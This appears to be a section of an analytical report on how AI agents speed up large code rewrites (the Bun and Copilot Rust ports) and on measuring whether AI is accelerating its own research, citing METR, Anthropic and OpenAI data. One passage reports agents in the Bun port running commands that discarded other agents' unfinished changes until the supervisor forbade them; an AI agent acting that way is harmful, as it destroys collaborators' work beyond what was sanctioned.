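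Factory owners had good reasons to delay switching to electric motors, since their buildings and steam engines still worked and replacing them early was expensive. Copying a program costs almost nothing, and installing it doesn't require a new building, so the analogy with motors is weak for code that runs inside one data centre. It is stronger for software used in a hospital or a factory, which brings benefits only after people change how they work, and those changes may also require new equipment or rules.

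### Large rewrites in 2026

For most of the history of software, rewriting a large program in another language was a notoriously bad idea. Rewrites done with AI are some of the best evidence of how quickly the cost of switching can fall.

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, consisted of 535,496 lines in the language Zig. Many of its crashes and memory leaks came from mistakes that the language Rust can prevent or catch automatically. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to port it to Rust, with no time for other improvements. Sumner did it in 11 days in May, about 33 times as fast in elapsed time, while supervising up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude at once. The port cost about $165,000 at list prices.

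If the agents had written the first draft instantly, the port would have taken about ten days instead of 11. They committed about 800,000 lines on the first day of coding, including lines they later replaced, but none of it worked yet. Two days later they were working through about 16,000 compiler errors. They then had to pass Bun's tests, which check more than a million conditions. When the complete test suite first ran on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later 23 still failed, and it took several more days for every test to pass on all six platforms.

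The port largely avoided the waiting between layers in the worked example, because the old program already defined how its parts fit together. Agents could translate all 1,448 files before any of them ran. As Willison (2026) notes, the tests also did not depend on the programming language, so the same tests could check both versions.

Adoption took longer than the port. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, began using the new version on 17 June, almost five weeks after Sumner merged it into the main project. On 8 July the new version was still available to the public only for early testing. The port had introduced 19 known regressions, most of them in code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Sumner and the rest of the Bun team work at Anthropic, so they had early access to the model and an interest in the model's success.

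GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agent produced over 800,000 lines of Rust, compared with about 780,000 in Bun, but took 14.5 weeks, about nine times as long. One difference was that GitHub kept improving and releasing the software throughout. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team moved the software to Rust in 128 separate changes. Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) reports 135 releases during the rewrite.

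Stephen Toub, the engineer who led the migration of GitHub Copilot's runtime to Rust, estimated that before AI agents it would have taken a whole team a year or two. It took roughly three weeks of Toub's time, and the AI use cost about $120,000. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that teammates also built parts of the system and reviewed the work, and that no human read all 800,000 lines. At 200 lines an hour, reading them would take one person about two working years. If people had checked every line, review would have been the slowest step unless many of them shared the work.

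Progress was fast even within the year. In an account Willison quoted in February, a person used hundreds of small prompts to direct AI agents in porting LibJS, the Ladybird browser's JavaScript engine, to Rust. The port produced about 25,000 lines in two weeks. Three months later, the Bun port produced about 40 times as many lines a day. The projects differed in difficulty and in how closely people controlled the work, so the increase wasn't due to better AI alone.

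Software also keeps changing after a port. *From Translation to Superset* (Wang and Sengupta, 2026) describes using a language model to translate OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI from 648,000 lines of Rust to 41,000 lines of Python while the original continued to change. Wang and Sengupta used public agent benchmarks to guide the corrections. If such translation becomes routine, a firm could keep its own version of a component up to date with the original instead of planning a large migration every few years. But two versions with the same benchmark score can still differ in ways that affect other programs.

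### How far teams of agents can divide the work

More agents help only if they can work without interfering with one another. About two minutes into the main run of the Bun port, some agents used commands that set aside or discarded others' unfinished changes. Sumner had to forbid these commands and divide the agents among four separate copies of the code. Later, a single slow search could freeze the shared disk for minutes. These problems took only hours to fix, but all the agents had to wait for the fixes.

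Such waiting may explain why controlled tests of agent teams give mixed results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared 180 configurations of single agents and teams. On a financial task that agents could divide into independent parts, a team with a central coordinator did about 81 per cent better than a single agent. On a task whose steps had to follow in order, every type of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse. The models were a year older than today's, so the percentages may no longer hold, but the pattern matches the table above, where extra agents help only if they have separate work to do.

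Tibo Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's work on Codex, says engineers can make work separable by defining clearly what each part of a program must do. Agents can then change anything inside one part without affecting the others. Sottiaux said that OpenAI sometimes has 100 agents contribute to the same project over a weekend, according to Long Yue of the news site Wallstreetcn. Growing a human team to that size would once have taken years. This evidence comes from an interview with a developer of the product and doesn't measure how much useful work the agents did.

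### What the rewrites leave out

Both large rewrites copied software that already existed. Engineer's Codex argues that copying suits agents because the old program serves as a specification, although agents tend to miss its hidden behaviour. A new design has no existing program to follow, and people may have to try several versions to find out what they want. Reorganising a software economy involves both kinds of work, and there is much better evidence about copying than about new design.

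Many old systems also have far fewer tests than Bun. A Microsoft job advertisement set a goal of one engineer rewriting a million lines in one month. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it "dangerously naive" to suggest that AI lets a few engineers modernise millions of lines within months. Sumner's port exceeded the advertised rate, at almost 1.5 million lines a month. But the objection still has force for a bank whose 30-year-old programs have few tests and depend on unwritten rules, because finding out what those programs do could take longer than replacing them.

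Neither project had to persuade outsiders to change at the same time, because the new version was designed to behave like the old one. A component that requires its users to behave differently would spread more slowly, for the reasons given in the example of the three programs and their data format.

### When AI changes the cost of adjustment

Every delay in these models depends on a number assumed to be fixed, such as the cost of change, the length of a test or the number of steps that must be done in sequence. An estimate based on past migrations therefore bounds the speed of future ones only while AI leaves these numbers unchanged. AI has already changed them for rewrites with good tests. A forecaster who in 2025 used Sumner's estimate of a year as the minimum time for porting Bun would have been proved wrong within months, by a factor of 33.

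Falling adjustment costs can also lead some firms to wait. Suppose a migration would save a firm $50,000 a month and costs $1 million today, but the cost halves every six months. Waiting a month reduces the cost by about $109,000, more than twice what the firm loses by keeping its old software. The firm does best to wait about seven months, until the cost has fallen to roughly $430,000. After that, waiting longer would lose more than it saves. Progress in AI slows adoption during those months, even though it makes the eventual migration much cheaper.

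These models would give a lasting upper bound on speed only if each delay had a minimum that AI could not reduce. Some tests plausibly have one. If a fault appears only after a program has served real users for a week, a faster computer may not reveal it sooner. If each of the twelve layers needs a week's trial, one after another, the rebuild takes at least 12 weeks even if agents write the code instantly. But an AI that could predict the fault from the code, or test all the layers in a single trial, would remove most of that time.

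## Measuring the strength of the feedback

None of these models can produce a forecast until someone measures how much a better AI system speeds up work on its successor. Cunningham and colleagues made a first attempt in September 2026. They split the feedback into three elasticities and multiply them. Progress in algorithms is a self-sustaining acceleration if

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

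The first factor is r. The second measures how much more research a laboratory gets done when its AI improves, and the third measures how much its AI improves when algorithms become more efficient. If the product of the three factors is above 1, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds enough research effort to produce more than another doubling, with no extra people or computers.

Capability here means a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

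### A threshold of 15 per cent a point

Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled every year. For the third factor, they compared models' ECI scores with the computation used to train them. Scores rise by about 6.5 points each time training computation grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). If doubling algorithmic efficiency helps as much as doubling computation, it adds about 4.5 points.

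They had almost no evidence for the second factor, so they calculated how large it would have to be:

1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.154

Each ECI point must therefore raise research effort by about 15 per cent (a logarithmic rate, equal to 17 per cent in ordinary terms). The loop would be at the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

For comparison, they took the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Studies at the start of that period had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift, meaning that they got four times as much done with AI as without it. Spread over 16 points, this gives

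ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

or about 9 per cent a point. The product of the three elasticities is then 0.56. Doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by 48 per cent, when it would take 100 per cent to keep growth from slowing. The uplift over those 16 points would have had to be about 12-fold to reach the threshold.

The choice of scale does not affect this result. If the index gave twice as many points for the same improvement, the second factor would halve and the third would double.

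### How firm the inputs are

The returns to research depend on how fast algorithms have improved, and published estimates differ widely. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of threefold to sixfold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues list a tenfold rate. The table changes only this rate in their calculation.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Returns to research | Effort needed per ECI point | Product at the reported uplift |
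|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% | 0.5 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 0.6 |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9% | 0.9 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |

The highest estimate would put the loop above the threshold even if the evidence about uplift stayed the same. But, as with Stockfish, dividing one growth rate by another is reliable only if both have been steady. If algorithms have recently started to improve faster, the last row overstates r.

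The growth of research effort is also uncertain. It is an average of the growth in researchers, computation for experiments and computation for running AI agents, weighted by what laboratories spend on each. Researchers and computation for experiments both grew about threefold a year, so the split between them makes no difference. The share spent on running agents matters, but Cunningham and colleagues had no data on it and assumed it was small. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If agents averaged 5 per cent of research spending over such a period, effort grew about 37 per cent faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. That would lower the returns to research to 0.73 and raise the threshold to 21 per cent.

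The third factor may be too high for a loop that runs on fixed hardware. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones, so some of the gain seems to depend on larger computers.

### What people mean by fourfold

The reported uplift is the least reliable number in the calculation. It comes from the system card (the report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points measure progress up to a different model, Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that relied on a staff survey. It objected to the survey's sample size and framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

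People may also report how much faster they work, when what matters is how much more valuable their work is. METR (2026) separated the two in a survey of technical workers. If someone uses AI to make 20 charts that nobody would otherwise have made, the speed-up on those charts is very large, but they add little to the research. The workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point over 16 points.

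Another way to estimate the uplift is to measure output. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR (2026) uses a standard formula to calculate that this implies an uplift of 2.8 (the square root of eight) if coding used to take half of a researcher's time. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

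Randomised trials avoid these problems but have become harder to run. In early 2025, METR found that developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI. A later round gave some evidence of a speed-up, but METR (2026) had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. METR considers it likely that AI now helps more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

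Even if researchers really became four times as productive, research effort would not quadruple, because experiments also need computers. If labour has a weight of one third, as in the estimates of spending at leading laboratories, effort rises only 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent per point, and the product of the elasticities falls to 0.19.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate the missing factor, which doesn't rely on people's opinions of their own productivity. Two studies together imply that one more ECI point is equivalent to running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the AI. If a laboratory spends a fifth of its research budget on running AI, a point raises research effort by 3 to 6 per cent. It would have to spend at least half of the budget this way to reach the threshold. But the studies cover different tasks and different generations of models, and neither is recent.

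All these alternatives except faster algorithmic progress imply a weaker loop than the original calculation. But an average over 16 points can hide an increase in how strongly productivity responds to each point. Suppose the first eight points raised productivity from 1 to 1.2 and the last eight raised it from 1.2 to 4. The average would still be 9 per cent a point, but over the last eight points it would be 15 per cent, almost exactly the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is probably increasing, and two of them call the calibration "very loose" in their METR note.

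### Faster progress at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published a more direct measurement. Its staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence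 METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

This is good evidence of faster growth, at least at one laboratory and on tasks with clear answers. More training computation does not seem to be the cause, and METR's researchers are confident of this, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). If they are right, progress in algorithms and training methods must have sped up by more than the headline figure. For example, suppose algorithms and training methods supplied half of the earlier progress and growing computation supplied the rest. If total progress doubled while computation kept growing at its old pace, the contribution from algorithms and training methods must have tripled.

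METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9. But a large contribution from AI does not by itself mean that the feedback loop is stronger in the sense of the three elasticities. A laboratory can get more help from AI because each agent is better at research or because it runs 100 times as many agents. Either could produce the same graph, but only the gains from better agents would continue on a fixed stock of chips.

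Two readers of the data have proposed other explanations. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, so the second speed-up could be the same change in training methods arriving later. Epoch AI also links the 2024 acceleration to reasoning models, though one of the four measures it examined showed no acceleration. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) fits the Anthropic scores with a single jump when the Mythos models appeared, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate.

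A jump alone fits the data less well. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the scores of the public models could be read as a jump, but the scores of newer internal models rule this out. The late arrival of reasoning methods is harder to dismiss as an explanation, since METR itself thinks that causes other than AI influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

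### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Later in November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. This loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code, before any further training. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the trend broke in February 2026, and by 0.156 a year afterwards. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) put the second rate at 7.1 times the first.

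The graph shows when OpenAI's models improved, which may not be when the research behind them happened. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Spud, a model from about March 2026, then applied two years of research at once, and later models used computing power that OpenAI had previously lacked a working method to use. A laboratory that makes steady research progress but applies it all at once in one model will produce a flat line followed by a steep one. On this reading, the break reflects accumulated human work and more computing power, and the feedback loop may be no stronger than before.

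Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, objects to using loss alone to limit AI development for the same reason, though he considers loss an excellent research tool.

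Loss can also improve sharply without a matching change in capability scores. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), OpenAI's loss departed from its trend while the ECI and another capability index did not. METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how well models use longer outputs. So a sevenfold change in the slope of the loss does not mean that AI capabilities are improving seven times as fast, and the slope cannot replace the ECI in the calibration.

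### Testing agents on research work

The second of the three factors has the least data, and testing AI on research work could supply some. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. The 2025 Claude models did better than the humans half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. This suggests that agents are getting better at part of research, but it does not show how much this speeds up research.

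A laboratory could also count the tasks its agents complete unaided, but success at tasks is not research progress either. Suppose that, without AI, researchers would spend a fifth of their time on tasks that take a few hours, that agents' success rate on these tasks doubles from 25 to 50 per cent, and that checking the results takes no time. The doubling would let the same researchers do only about 6 per cent more research. The gain would be larger if agents also took on longer tasks, or work that nobody previously had time for.

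Researchers' choice of tasks would also complicate the trend. The success rate would rise if researchers learned which tasks agents do well and assigned more of those, and it would fall if they gave better agents harder tasks.

More spending can also raise success. If a laboratory lets its agents attempt every task several times, the agents complete more tasks even though the model is no better. The 100-fold growth that OpenAI reported in six months shows how quickly this input can rise.

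### Why past data do not settle the parameters

Even complete records from every laboratory might not be enough to determine how strong the feedback would be with AI doing the research, because the number of researchers and the amount of computation rose together. Suppose both tripled every year. Research effort would then also triple every year, whether labour has a weight of 0.8 and computation 0.2 or the reverse, so the records would fit both cases equally well. But if AI then supplied 1,000 times as much labour with computation fixed, effort would rise 250-fold in the first case and fourfold in the second. Whitfill and Wu tried to separate the two inputs by using changes in their prices, and got opposite answers.

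Records of a laboratory's inputs also omit work done elsewhere. Ho and Whitfill point out that language models use ideas from academic research and other fields, such as computer vision. If that outside effort grew more slowly than the laboratories' effort, total effort grew more slowly than recorded effort, and the returns to research, r, are higher than estimated. For example, if laboratories tripled their effort each year, outside effort doubled and both mattered equally, r would be 1.2 instead of 1.

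AI labour may also behave differently from human labour. Cunningham and colleagues combine people, agents and experiments into a single quantity of research effort so that they can apply returns measured on humans to AI. But extra copies of a model may add few new ideas. When METR let agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, the agents found cheap improvements at first, but progress more or less stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1 per cent. A next-generation model might have gone further, but past data on adding people could not be used to predict how much further.

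Even if researchers knew all three elasticities exactly today, they could not tell whether growth would become singular, because the elasticities could change as capability rises.

### Experiments and missing data

Experiments can separate the effects of inputs that have historically grown together. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computation budgets and comparing how much they innovate. They also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, since a laboratory that can rely on small runs needs far less computation for research. Their third proposal is to vary a model's algorithms and data separately to find out how much each contributed to past progress. They concede that a test at the largest scale costs as much as a leading model, so few organisations could run one.

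Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying labour as well, using AI agents in place of human teams to make this cheaper. A survey would be cheaper still. It would ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both. If doubling either input alone would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, each is a bottleneck for the other.

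One proposal for measuring the second elasticity is a randomised trial in which some teams get a more capable model than others. A one-point difference between models would be very hard to detect, because at the threshold it would raise output by only about 15 per cent. If the output of similar teams typically varies by about half, reliably detecting that gain would take roughly 170 teams in each group. A five-point difference would more than double output at the threshold, so about seven teams in each group would be enough. But a laboratory would then have to keep its best model from half of those teams for months, and agree on how to measure their research.

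Much of the other information they request already exists inside the companies. The list includes the computation used to train each model since 2024, the numbers of researchers and engineers, spending on experiments and on running AI for research, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. Data on spending on AI agents would be especially useful, because it is needed both to measure the growth of research effort and to estimate the missing elasticity by the second route.

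### Forecasts revised in November

Forecasters have made predictions without such data. According to Mowshowitz, METR's assessment of Anthropic led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. Mowshowitz had already made major forecast changes and made only minor ones in response. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on the share of its research done by AI. If that trend continues, Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating all of it by the end of the year. The extrapolation assumes that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones.

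An estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory is a reason to expect the next milestones sooner, because the same research takes less time. Similarly, the initial speed-up in Forethought's simulation largely determined how much progress occurred in the first year. The estimate is much weaker evidence about whether acceleration will continue after AI takes over the research, because that depends on the returns to research and on bottlenecks that may not yet have appeared.

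Some forecasters had expected a much smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective computation, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Skilled forecasters from outside the field gave 8 per cent. METR's estimate for Anthropic, about twofold, uses a different measure and so does not settle that question, but it came three years before the 2029 deadline.

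The revised dates depend on what caused Anthropic's acceleration. If AI caused most of it, better models should speed up research further. If it came mainly from reasoning methods that Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI, the faster pace could continue without increasing further, and part of the revision would have been a mistake.
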